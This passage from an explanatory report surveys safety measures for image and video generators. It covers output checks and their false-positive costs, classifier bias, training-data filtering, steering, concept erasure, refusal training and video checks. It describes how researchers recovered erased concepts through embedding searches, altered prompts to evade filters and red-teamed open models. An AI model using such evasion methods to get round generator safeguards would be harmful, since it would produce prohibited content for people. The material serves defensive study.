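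The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless pictures the strict check would block. The number could be large, because at a threshold of 0.05 the check blocks a picture even if the classifier finds only slight signs of sexual content. An operator would need to know this number before adopting the threshold.

### What strictness costs harmless users

OpenAI published, as percentages, how often Sora 2's output check missed harmful clips and how often it blocked acceptable ones. The test used a version of the model without its usual refusals to generate clips from thousands of prompts that testers had written to challenge the safeguards.

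| Category | Prohibited clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 95.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 | 0.9 |
| Self-harm | 99.7 | 5.4 |
| Political persuasion | 95.5 | 1.3 |

Self-harm has both the highest catch rate and the highest rate of wrongful blocks. OpenAI may have set a stricter threshold for it because a missed clip could harm a vulnerable viewer. Harmless clips on the subject may also be harder to tell apart from prohibited ones.

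As with prompt filters, wrongful blocks can outnumber correct ones when prohibited requests are rare. Suppose users make 10,000 clips with violent themes, of which 100 are prohibited. At the rates in the table, the check blocks 95 of the prohibited clips and 297 harmless ones, so about three out of four blocked clips are harmless. Ordinary clips are probably easier to judge than the ones in this test, so the check would make fewer mistakes on them. But a film student who works on war scenes would have far more clips wrongly blocked than someone who makes birthday cards.

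Adding filters can also block more harmless pictures. If two filters each block 3 percent of harmless pictures, together they block 3 percent when they block the same ones and 5.9 percent (1 − 0.97²) when their errors are independent. The operator wants the filters to miss different prohibited pictures but block the same harmless ones, and there is no obvious way to arrange both.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports results for an earlier image generator, using a test set drawn from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. With the filters alone, the system produced prohibited output in 4.5 percent of cases and wrongly refused in 5.9 percent. Adding refusals by the chat model cut prohibited output by about a third, to 2.9 percent, but more than doubled wrongful refusals, to 14.4 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends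 on how serious the prevented harm is. Most people would accept it for terrorist recruitment posters, but probably not for mildly bloody film stills.

The problem extends beyond one company. *OVERT* (2025) tested five leading image generators on a benchmark of 4,600 harmless and 1,785 unsafe prompts, and found widespread refusals of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts were written to resemble the kind that generators wrongly refuse, so the results describe difficult cases rather than everyday use.

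Wrongful blocks also affect some people more than others. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on thousands of photographs that contained nothing prohibited. A classifier from LAION, an organisation that compiles image collections, flagged 18.5 percent of the pictures of women in one collection and 0.7 percent of the pictures of men. Many of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sport. The gap was much smaller in a second collection, where the classifier flagged 5.1 percent of the pictures of women and 0.8 percent of the pictures of men.

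The Stable Diffusion checker had a smaller gap between women and men. It flagged 5.5 percent of the pictures of women and 4.1 percent of those of men in the first collection, and the rates were almost equal in the second. Overall, it flagged 4.7 percent of the pictures in the first collection and 1.2 percent in the second. Its mistakes included photographs of sausages and doughnuts, presumably because their shapes resemble something in its list of concepts. It also flagged 9.1 percent of the pictures of children and 4.0 percent of those of adults. Leu and colleagues note that many of the flagged children were babies who were naked or in nappies, and the lower thresholds that the checker applies when it detects a child may have contributed.

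Some associations are harder to anticipate. When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked eight of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. This happened because CLIP gives pictures of Trump embeddings close to one of the 17 stored concepts. An operator that measured only the average rate of wrongful blocks would have missed how much higher the rate was for Trump.

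An operator can set different thresholds for different users and uses. OpenAI set stricter ones for users who might be under 18 and for clips that appeared in Sora 2's public feed. Wrongly keeping a clip out of the feed does less harm than blocking it entirely, because the person who made it can still have it.

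## Safety built into the generator

Prompt filters and output checks are separate from the generator, so they work only if whoever runs it keeps them on. A hosted model, such as GPT-Image-2, runs on its developer's or a cloud company's computers, so users can't switch the filters off. The operator can patch a weakness soon after someone reports it and can suspend accounts that repeatedly try to get around the filters. With an open model, such as Stable Diffusion, anyone can download the weights (the numbers a network learns in training) and run the generator privately without the filters. The developer never sees users' requests and can't patch copies that people already have.

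*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that a public website used Stable Diffusion to make pictures the model's own output check would have withheld. Developers of open models therefore try to change the generator itself so that it seldom produces prohibited material, even without a filter. Operators of hosted models can use the same methods alongside their filters.

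### Filtering the training data

The most direct approach is to remove prohibited pictures from the training data, so that the generator never learns from them. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by training the same generator on several versions of a collection of about eight million captioned pictures. LlavaGuard, a vision-language judge, had flagged 1.2 percent of the original collection as unsafe. One version left out all the flagged pictures, and two others contained extra copies of them. Each generator then received 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe pictures and 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the results as percentages.

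| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe results, risky prompts | Unsafe results, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 (original collection) | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 28.2 | 1.0 |
| 9.6 | 29.2 | 0.5 |

Filtering made no measurable difference for harmless prompts. For risky prompts, filtering the original collection cut the rate of unsafe outputs by about a fifth. The researchers reported a reduction of about 35 percent, but their baseline was a version with 5 percent unsafe pictures, created by duplication. LlavaGuard also judged the results, though three other classifiers ranked the main versions in the same order.

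The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into a collection of one million instead of eight million, the unsafe rate across all prompts rose from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Each generator trained for the same number of steps, so the one with the smaller collection also trained on each unsafe picture more often. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained another generator for twice as long on data with 0.6 percent unsafe pictures. This doubled its exposure to them but left the unsafe rate almost unchanged, at 18.8 percent compared with 18.4. A developer that can't check every picture on the web can therefore still benefit from removing a large share of the unsafe ones.

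Even the generator with no flagged pictures in its training data produced unsafe results for 16.6 percent of all prompts. The filter may have missed some unsafe pictures, so the researchers trained another generator only on pictures that all four classifiers labeled safe. The rate fell only to 13.6 percent. They conclude that the generator can combine harmless things it has learned into something unsafe. For example, a model that has learned to draw knives, red liquid and people lying down could combine them into a murder scene. The judge may also have wrongly labeled some of the 13.6 percent as unsafe.

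The training pictures in these tests were AI-made. With 1.5 million filtered pictures from the web instead, the rate was 23.1 percent. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe meanings, helped more than stricter filtering and lowered the rate for the original filtered collection to 9.6 percent.

Filtering worked best for nudity and sexual content. It had little effect on hate and self-harm content, probably because these depend more on how the parts of a scene relate. Friedrich and colleagues found a similar difference across 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The overall share of unsafe results rose by about six percentage points a year, with hate and self-harm rising fastest, while nudity stayed flat. This may be because developers mostly filter out nudity, but newer models may also be better at drawing what a prompt asks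 for.

Filtering had little measured effect on picture quality. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), the usual measure, compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and a lower score is better. It was 28.1 with the filtered data and 27.9 with the original.

The safety gain was easier to lose. Developers usually fine-tune a generator by training it further on a smaller collection, often to make its pictures more attractive. When the researchers fine-tuned their cleanest generator on pictures that all four classifiers considered safe, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent. It was still safer than the other generators after the same fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The rate may have risen because fine-tuning made the generator better at drawing in general, including drawing unsafe things.

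Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data, because a generator needs some knowledge of a concept to steer away from it. But their own tests suggest that filtering the data need not seriously interfere with steering. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content from its training data, became safer still when the researchers added steering.

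### Steering away from a concept

Safe Latent Diffusion, the method that Schramowski and colleagues propose, leaves the weights alone and changes each denoising step. It builds on classifier-free guidance, which many diffusion models use to make a picture follow its prompt. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the compressed picture z twice, once without the prompt, ε(z), and once with it, ε(z, p). The program then exaggerates the difference:

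guided estimate = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z))

A larger s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third estimate, ε(z, S), where S is a short text that lists prohibited subjects such as violence and blood. It subtracts a correction γ:

steered estimate = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ)

γ = μ · (ε(z, S) − ε(z))

The program calculates μ separately for each number in the compressed picture:

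μ = min(1, k · |ε(z, p) − ε(z, S)|) if ε(z, p) − ε(z, S) < λ, and 0 otherwise

Here k is the strength of the steering, and λ determines how many of the numbers it affects. (The published formula has "max" where this one has "min", but the accompanying text describes a cap of 1.)

The table uses invented values to show how one step changes two numbers from the compressed picture. The guidance strength s is 3, k is 1,000, λ is 0.01, and the step subtracts a tenth of the estimated noise.

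| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Noise estimate without a prompt | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise estimate with the prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Noise estimate with the prohibited concept | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| μ | 1 | 0 |
| Guided estimate without steering | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Steered estimate | −0.50 | 0.70 |
| Next value without steering | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Next value with steering | 0.85 | 0.73 |

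For the first number, the prompt and the prohibited concept both raise the noise estimate above 0.10. The correction is 1 × (0.50 − 0.10), or 0.40, so the steered estimate is 0.10 + 3 × (0.20 − 0.40), or −0.50. Steering raises the number itself to 0.85, whereas guidance towards the prohibited concept would have lowered it to 0.67. For the second number, the prompt and the concept shift the estimate in opposite directions, so μ is 0 and the step proceeds as usual. Over many steps, this should remove the blood from a battle scene and keep most of the rest.

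The full method usually waits several steps before steering, so that the layout of the picture can form first, and it carries part of each correction over to later steps. The condition with λ is only a rough test of whether the prompt and the concept agree. If both had lowered the estimate and the concept had lowered it further, μ would have been 0 even though they agreed. The strongest setting uses such a high λ that steering affects almost every number.

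Schramowski and colleagues tested four steering strengths on their I2P benchmark of 4,703 prompts, generating ten pictures per prompt. Without steering, the classifiers Q16 and NudeNet flagged 39 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures. The four settings reduced that share to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent. Violence was harder to suppress than most categories and fell from 43 to 14 percent at the strongest setting. The researchers estimate that the classifiers' false-positive rate is about as high as the lowest figures, so many of the pictures still flagged may have been harmless.

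They also claim that steering doesn't harm picture quality, but FID rose from 14.4 to 18.8 at the strongest setting. In their user study, people rated the steered picture at least as good as the original about 63 percent of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that people preferred the steered pictures.

Steering slows generation somewhat because the network makes three estimates per step instead of two. A bigger problem for open models is that steering is part of the program that runs the generator, so anyone running the program can leave steering out as easily as they can leave out a filter.

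### Editing the weights

Concept erasure changes a model's weights after the main training. It takes much less computation than filtering the data and retraining, and it adds no separate component that a user could leave out. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which erases a concept using only its name, without pictures of it.

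Their aim is to make a picture x less probable the more strongly it suggests the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(c | x) is the probability, according to the original generator, that x shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the concept is a lighthouse and the original generator is equally likely to make two pictures, one with a 90 percent probability of showing a lighthouse and one with a 10 percent probability. With η at 1, the new generator is nine times as likely to make the second picture as the first.

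A diffusion model doesn't calculate these probabilities, but its noise estimates indicate which changes would make a picture more probable. The aim therefore becomes a training target for the noise estimate. Let θ* be the original weights, which stay frozen, and θ the weights of the copy that the developer edits. The target is

ε_θ(z, c) → ε_θ*(z) − η · (ε_θ*(z, c) − ε_θ*(z))

*CRCE* (2025), which presents a later erasure method, describes the training loss as the squared difference between the copy's estimate and its target. For the first number in the table above, the original network's estimates were 0.10 without a prompt and 0.50 with the prohibited concept. With η at 1, the target is 0.10 − (0.50 − 0.10), or −0.30. The copy starts at 0.50, so its loss is 0.80², or 0.64. Training reduces the loss by moving the estimate towards −0.30. After training, a prompt that names the concept leads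 the generator away from it without extra steering.

Gandikota and colleagues made two versions of ESD. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture, so it mainly acts when a prompt names the concept. It suits erasing an artist's style because it disturbs other styles less. ESD-u edits the other layers and suppresses the concept more broadly. The researchers used it for nudity, which can appear in a picture even if the prompt doesn't mention it. ESD-u removed more nudity than Safe Latent Diffusion or the versions of Stable Diffusion trained on filtered data did.

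ESD can damage unrelated parts of a picture, according to *All but One* (2023). In tests reported in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), ESD preserved the quality of other objects, but the model still drew some churches after researchers had used ESD to erase them. ESD may also not work with newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes it as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which handles noise differently.

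### Suppressing a concept or removing it

An edited generator that no longer draws lighthouses on request may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may only have stopped responding to the word. In a simple test, the pictures look the same either way. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first case removal and the second avoidance, and tests seven erasure methods to find out which case each is closer to.

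Erased concepts often reappeared when the researchers searched for other inputs or supplied part of a picture. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, ten kinds of object and three art styles. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept (lower is better). The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts (higher is better).

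| Method | Plain prompts | After searching for prompts | After searching for embeddings | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

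All seven methods did well on plain prompts, but four of them failed badly when the researchers searched for embeddings that bring back the erased concept. That search requires access to the model's internals, which users of an open model have but users of a hosted service don't. Gandikota and colleagues had claimed that a user can't get around ESD even with access to the weights. Their claim holds for someone who only switches off a filter, but not for someone who runs this kind of search.

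Adversarially trained erasure includes such a search in the training. In general form, the developer solves

min over θ of max over c′ of L(θ, c′)

where L is the erasure loss and c′ is any input that might still bring the concept back. The inner search finds the inputs that the current erasure handles worst, and the outer training adjusts the weights to handle them. STEREO combines a search of this kind with further fine-tuning. RECE, from *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), does something similar with a direct calculation. It edits the cross-attention weights, works out an embedding that still produces the concept, erases that too, and repeats the process.

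Thorough erasure harms other concepts. With STEREO, the classifier recognised only 52.8 percent of the unrelated concepts, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE, and the pictures also matched their prompts less well. Gradient ascent, which trains the generator to make the concept less likely and involves no adversarial search, did nearly as much damage. This suggests the damage comes mainly from how completely a method erases a concept. Concepts share visual features, so weights that help draw nude bodies also help draw ordinary portraits.

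RECE did much less damage and resisted the prompt search fairly well, but the embedding search recovered the concept in 58 percent of its pictures. It might be a reasonable choice for a hosted service, where users can only type prompts, but a poor one for an open model.

Even STEREO's erasure was incomplete. When the researchers gave the STEREO-treated model a picture that the original generator had denoised for ten of 50 steps, it finished the picture with the erased concept 21.2 percent of the time, compared with only 3.2 percent for a model treated with gradient ascent. This test is weaker evidence than the searches that a model retains the concept, because the unfinished picture already contained some information about it.

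Newer methods change how the concept is defined or where it is erased. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) criticises AdvUnlearn, another adversarially trained method, for searching only among texts, and defines the concept with images as well as words. *VisualErase* (2026) redirects the image as it is generated. HiRM, from *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), edits only the text encoder, and its developers report that it resists adversarial prompts. This edit leaves the denoising network's representation of the concept intact, so by Lu and colleagues' distinction it is closer to avoidance than to removal.

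Lu and colleagues tested objects and art styles, which a classifier can recognise fairly easily. Their results provide little evidence about erasing hate or extremism, where it is hard even to name the concept to erase. Erasing swastikas would also prevent the generator from depicting one for a history textbook.

### Disciplined Diffusion

The defence in *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) tries to avoid damaging harmless pictures by acting only on risky prompts and changing only part of the picture. A small network adjusts the prompt's CLIP embedding to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly. The system then finds the most similar prompts in a stored collection of harmful and harmless examples, normally 11 from each group. A second small network turns the prompt's distances to the two groups into a safety score. Comparing the prompt with groups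 of examples should be harder to fool than comparing it with one prohibited phrase at a time.

If the score is high enough, the generator works as usual. Otherwise, it makes a provisional picture that the user doesn't receive. The system divides the compressed version of this picture into patches, adds noise to one patch at a time, and measures how much less the picture resembles the harmful examples. A large drop means the patch probably contains the harmful content. The system blurs those areas and returns the rest unchanged. The researchers hope this will also slow attackers down, because they learn less about the filter's limit from a partly blurred picture than from a refusal.

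They compared the system with six other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, measuring how much each reduced the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found, compared with the undefended generator. The table gives the percentage reductions for prompts that earlier researchers had altered to evade filters and for the sexual prompts in I2P.

| Defence | Altered prompts | I2P, sexual |
|---|---|---|
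| Disciplined Diffusion | 99.5 | 96.7 |
| SafeGen | 98.2 | 92.7 |
| ESD | 84.2 | 63.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 81.8 | 82.6 |
| Stable Diffusion output check | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (filtered data) | 64.9 | 47.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 44.5 | 34.3 |

SafeGen edits the layers that relate different parts of a picture to each other, so its protection doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. On ordinary prompts, its pictures matched their prompts almost as well as pictures made without a defence, with a CLIP score of 24.45 compared with 24.56. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the score to 23.03.

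The ranking is plausible, but the near-perfect figures are not reliable. When the researchers tested the system's parts separately, the complete system removed 92.8 percent of the nudity, not 99.5 percent, on what is apparently the same set of altered prompts. A version that blocked every flagged prompt removed only 74.5 percent, although the system flagged about 99 percent of those prompts and blocking them should have removed nearly all the nudity. The paper also describes the example results as newly composed pictures without any blur, although blurring is the only change in its stated method.

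The results here also depend on which classifier judges the pictures. NudeNet missed most violations in the RISE study, so a low NudeNet count doesn't mean that a picture is safe. When the researchers used Stable Diffusion's output check instead, 14 to 24 percent of the adversarial prompts still produced a harmful picture, depending on the prompts and the threshold.

The tests used fixed sets of prompts, and the altered prompts targeted other defences. They therefore don't show what happens when an attacker adapts to Disciplined Diffusion, or whether returning a picture gives attackers less information than refusing. They also cover only nudity. Blurring would be less useful against propaganda, where the harm often comes from the whole scene. Like steering, the system runs alongside the generator, so anyone who downloads an open model can leave it out.

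### Refusal training

Generators built on language models have another option, which is to train the language model to decline. In the usual method, the developer collects requests paired with suitable replies and trains the model to make those replies more probable. For each example, the loss is

−log P(reply | request)

If the model gives a suitable refusal a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.11. The training examples should also include harmless requests that resemble prohibited ones, paired with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse anything that mentions a weapon. A suitable reply can also be a safe alternative, such as a battle scene without visible injuries. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's own replies and training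 makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

A model trained to refuse can take the whole conversation into account, but it can misjudge a request in the same ways as a language-model judge. Most of the public evidence comes from developers' tests of complete products. OpenAI, for instance, found that refusals by the chat model reduced prohibited output but also led to many more wrongful refusals. Such tests can't always isolate the effect of the training. For example, the thinking mode of Images 2.0 did better than the standard mode, but the two modes differ in other ways.

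Building an image generator on a language model doesn't by itself make it safe. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares five open generators built on multimodal language models, including BAGEL and Janus Pro, with diffusion models. The researchers disabled all external safeguards and collected 82,880 pictures with their prompts. The generators built on language models produced more unsafe pictures than the diffusion models. As the title suggests, a model that understands requests better can also follow prohibited ones more faithfully.

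The protection refusal training gives also depends on who runs the system. On a hosted service, a refusal from the language model can keep the image generator from running. But refusal training doesn't change the weights of a separate denoising network, which can still generate whatever it could before. Someone who runs an open model can choose which parts to use and train the language model further. Friedrich and colleagues' fine-tuning result suggests that later training can easily weaken earlier safety work, though they tested filtered training data, not refusals.

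### More than 200 open models in use

Most of these studies test one or two well-known generators, but people also use thousands of modified versions. Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosts many generators that users have fine-tuned for a particular style or subject. *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 200 text-to-image models from the site with three published attacks.

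They found that attack success rates based only on an automated detector were too high, because some flagged pictures had lost the meaning of the request or were badly distorted. Their refined metric, Advanced ASR, is meant to count a picture only if it is unsafe, keeps the meaning of the request and looks plausible. Suppose a detector flags 40 of 100 pictures. If 12 of these have nothing to do with the request and another 8 are too garbled to recognise, the attack success rate falls from 40 to 20 percent.

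The added conditions make the metric a better measure of what an attacker gains, but they also let a model score low because its pictures are garbled or off the subject. Improving the quality of its pictures could then raise its score without any change to its safety. The plausibility condition also excludes flawed pictures that a viewer might still find disturbing.

By this measure, many of the modified models kept some of their safety even without added safeguards. Han and colleagues conclude that modification doesn't always make a model unsafe and that its effects vary widely. Friedrich and colleagues' results are more pessimistic, with fine-tuning raising the unsafe rate of every model. Both findings can hold, because a model's unsafe rate can rise substantially while most risky prompts still don't produce an unsafe result.

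Several of the high-risk models openly advertised sexual or otherwise explicit content. Others seemed harmless from their makers' descriptions, and their unsafe behaviour appeared only in testing. Friedrich and colleagues' experiment shows that fine-tuning on harmless pictures could produce such a model by accident. A company that builds a children's drawing app on a downloaded model therefore needs to test the exact version it plans to use rather than rely on the model's description.

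Han and colleagues reported the high-risk cases to Hugging Face. The site can remove a model, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

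## Video and harm that unfolds over time

The filters and safer generators described so far can also be used for video, because a clip is a series of pictures. But the order of the pictures or the soundtrack can also make a clip break the rules. Many video generators accept a starting image, so part of a request may not be in words.

### What a sequence adds

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TrajShield*, distinguish two ways in which a clip can be unsafe. Let v₁ to v_T be its frames. A frame test, F, gives 1 for a frame that breaks the rules by itself and 0 otherwise. A sequence test, G, does the same for a run of frames in order. The clip is unsafe if

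max over t of F(v_t) = 1, or max over t₁ ≤ t₂ of G(v_t₁, …, v_t₂) = 1

The sequence test is meant for clips in which every frame would pass on its own. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a figure stepping over a railing and a crowd closing around a person.

Under this definition, a sequence of harmless frames can be harmful, but context can't make a clip safe if one of its frames looks harmful on its own. In a staged fight, for example, two actors trade blows, then bow and laugh. One frame shows a fist against a cheek, so a strict frame test makes the whole clip unsafe, even though the bow shows that the fight was staged.

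A video of a crowd running from smoke is news when a reporter narrates it but propaganda when the soundtrack is a chant praising the bombers. The frames and their order are identical in both versions, so a safety check also has to cover the sound.

In a safety demonstration, a worker in a harness steps off a platform and a rope stops the fall. No frame shows an injury. If the clip ends before the rope tightens, the worker appears to fall to their death, even though every frame is also in the full version. The sequence test is the right one for this case.

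A starting image can also carry part of a request's meaning. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who uploads a picture of two presidential candidates and asks the generator to make "these two people" hug. The picture and the words are each harmless, but the resulting video could be used as fake news.

### How a video output check works

The simplest video check runs an image classifier on a sample of frames and keeps the highest score. That score doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so a clip of a woman climbing out over a bridge railing would get the same score as the same frames in reverse, which would show her climbing back to safety.

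A clip-level check gives one model several frames in order. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small vision-language model, which receives the written policy and at most one frame per second of video. A small classifier turns the model's internal activations into probabilities for seven classes, one safe and six unsafe. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, the system accepts that class. Otherwise, a captioning model describes each frame, and the vision-language model reasons about the clip, the captions and the probabilities before giving a verdict.

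The small classifier took about 0.04 seconds and the slow stage about five seconds. The average was 1.76 seconds per clip, which suggests that about a third of the clips needed the slow stage. Gemma 4, a much larger open model, took 9.5 seconds.

On AI-made clips, SafeLens had an average accuracy of 76.7 percent across the seven classes, compared with 59.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 was more accurate on violence (84.1 percent to 65.7) and on safe clips (90.8 percent to 79.5). An operator that used SafeLens to block clips would therefore wrongly block about one in five of the safe test clips. SafeLens's accuracy on violence understates how many violent clips the operator would block, because a violent clip put in another unsafe class counts as an error, but the operator would still block it.

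### What happens between sampled frames

Suppose a check takes one frame every half second, and a prohibited event lasts 0.2 seconds. If the event is equally likely to start at any moment, the chance that a sampled frame falls within it is

0.2 / 0.5 = 40 percent

The chance of sampling the event is its length divided by the sampling interval, up to 100 percent. Cao and colleagues give the same rule in frames: a check that samples k of N frames has at most a kd/N probability of catching an event that lasts d frames. A ten-second clip at 25 frames per second has 250 frames, so for 20 sampled frames and a five-frame event, the result is again 20 × 5 / 250, or 40 percent.

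| Frames sampled per second | Chance of sampling a 0.2-second event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 5 or more | 100% |

The classifier must also recognise the event in the frame it receives. If it does so 80 percent of the time, sampling two frames per second catches the event 32 percent of the time. Denser sampling raises this figure but also gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless frame had an independent 0.1 percent chance of causing one, checking 160 frames would block 15 percent of harmless clips. Neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to coincide, so the actual increase in false alarms should be smaller.

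Cao and colleagues measured the effect of denser sampling on an open generator that streams its output. The generator makes about five seconds of video in seven chunks and shows the viewer each chunk as soon as it is ready. A check that waits for the finished clip would be too late, so they counted the harmful frames a viewer sees before the check stops the stream. The table gives the average count for unsafe prompts.

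| Check | Harmful frames shown | Harmless streams interrupted | Checking time per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 0% | 0 s |
| Image check, 2 frames per second | 12.1 | 0.9% | 2.2 s |
| Image check, 16 frames per second | 9.4 | 1.3% | 4.6 s |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.9 s |
| Video model on suspicious chunks | 2.4 | 0.4% | 0.6 s |

The generator produces 16 frames per second, and the denser image check covered every frame. It still let through an average of 9.4 harmful frames, only about three fewer than the check at two frames per second, so gaps between sampled frames explain only a minority of the sparser check's misses. The video model, which analyzes each chunk as a clip, missed far less and took less than half as long as the denser image check. Generating the stream took 13.1 seconds, so running the video model on every chunk would add only about a seventh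 to the computing time.

This comparison favours the video model, because the same model helped to label which chunks were harmful. The researchers therefore had an unrelated model relabel the chunks, and the ranking of the defences stayed the same. Fifty people also judged chunks. By their labels, viewers would have seen 48.6 harmful frames on 70 complete streams without a defence, and 1.2 with the video model running on every chunk.

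The last row of the table is the researchers' own defence. A small network uses numbers from inside the generator to score each chunk before it becomes pictures, and the video model checks only the suspicious chunks. This cut the number of frames the video model checked in a harmless stream from 80.1 to 5.3. Choosing about as many chunks at random left 37.2 harmful frames, so the small network's scores were useful. But checking fewer chunks weakens the defence against users who resubmit prompts. When the researchers simulated such users, the number of harmful frames shown rose from 2.5 to 8.3, compared with a rise from 0.9 to 2.3 when the video model checked every chunk.

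### T2VSafetyBench

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for unsafe video. Eleven of its 12 categories could apply equally to images: explicit sexual content, suggestive content, violence, gore, frightening or grotesque scenes, crime, discrimination, politically sensitive subjects, false information, the likenesses of public figures, and copyrighted or trademarked material. The remaining category, temporal risk, covers clips whose frames look harmless individually but harmful in sequence. The harm may come from a series of actions, an object that turns into something else, or elements that gain meaning together, such as successive subtitles. Some later studies count these three forms separately, for a total of 14 categories.

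The benchmark has 4,400 prompts. Miao and colleagues took 2,325 from a collection of 1.67 million prompts by real users, generated 1,230 with GPT-4, and produced 845 with published attack methods. They selected the user prompts by keeping those that a text classifier scored above 0.8 for offensive content, then reviewing them by hand. This probably favours explicitly harmful prompts, which are the easiest for a prompt filter to catch.

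GPT-4 also judged the clips. It received one frame per second, the original prompt and a definition of the category, and scored each clip from 0 to 100 percent, with anything above 50 percent counted as unsafe. Sixty volunteers watched the full clips, with at least three people per clip, and the average correlation between their judgments and GPT-4's was 0.83. For temporal risk the correlation was 0.89, but GPT-4 flagged 10.1 percent of one generator's clips, while people flagged 4.3 percent.

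At one frame per second, GPT-4 received only three or four frames of a typical clip. Miao and colleagues justify this rate by noting that generators at the time produced only gradual changes. That rate would be hard to defend for newer generators that can show fast action.

In 2024, GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged harm that unfolds over time in 81 percent of the relevant clips from one generator, Pika, and in at most about 10 percent of those from the other three. Miao and colleagues attributed the low rates to weak generators that couldn't produce the sequences the prompts described, and predicted that the risk would grow as generators improved. Newer results fit this prediction. When Zou and colleagues tested six commercial services, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the rates in the three temporal categories ranged from 20 to 98 percent. The two studies used different judges and selections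 of prompts, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

### SafeGen-Bench and starting images

SafeGen-Bench tests requests in which a user uploads a starting image. It has 392 image-prompt pairs in ten categories. Ma and colleagues collected images from sources such as photo collections and online videos, had GPT-4o write prompts that would lead to prohibited clips, and revised the prompts by hand. When a category needed two people and the image had only one, they added a person from another picture.

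In reported tests, a text filter and an image filter, each used alone, failed 80 percent of the time across seven categories. Both did better on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, where the prompt often states the harm. In other cases, the harm depends on the image and the prompt together. A picture of hands next to a knife, for example, can become a video of cooking or of a stabbing, depending on the prompt. A filter that checks both inputs together should do better when each looks harmless on its own, though it would still have to predict what the generator will make from them.

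The researchers also altered the self-harm and misinformation prompts in two ways intended to evade filters. They ran the altered prompts on three open generators, for 12 comparisons with the originals. The generators struggled to follow the altered prompts. Video quality fell in ten of the comparisons, and so did the unsafety score that GPT-4o gave the clips. On CogVideoX, for instance, the self-harm score fell from 70.8 to 32.0 with one method and 40.5 with the other. The text filter caught between 9 and 13 percent of the altered self-harm prompts, down from 35 percent of the originals.

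This protection may not last. The generators tested are old, and a newer one that interprets unusual wording better could turn more of the altered prompts into the clips they describe.

### TrajShield: predicting what happens next

A video generator has to invent events that the prompt leaves out. Zou and colleagues give the example of a prompt describing two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. It mentions no violence, but the generator may continue the scene with a fight.

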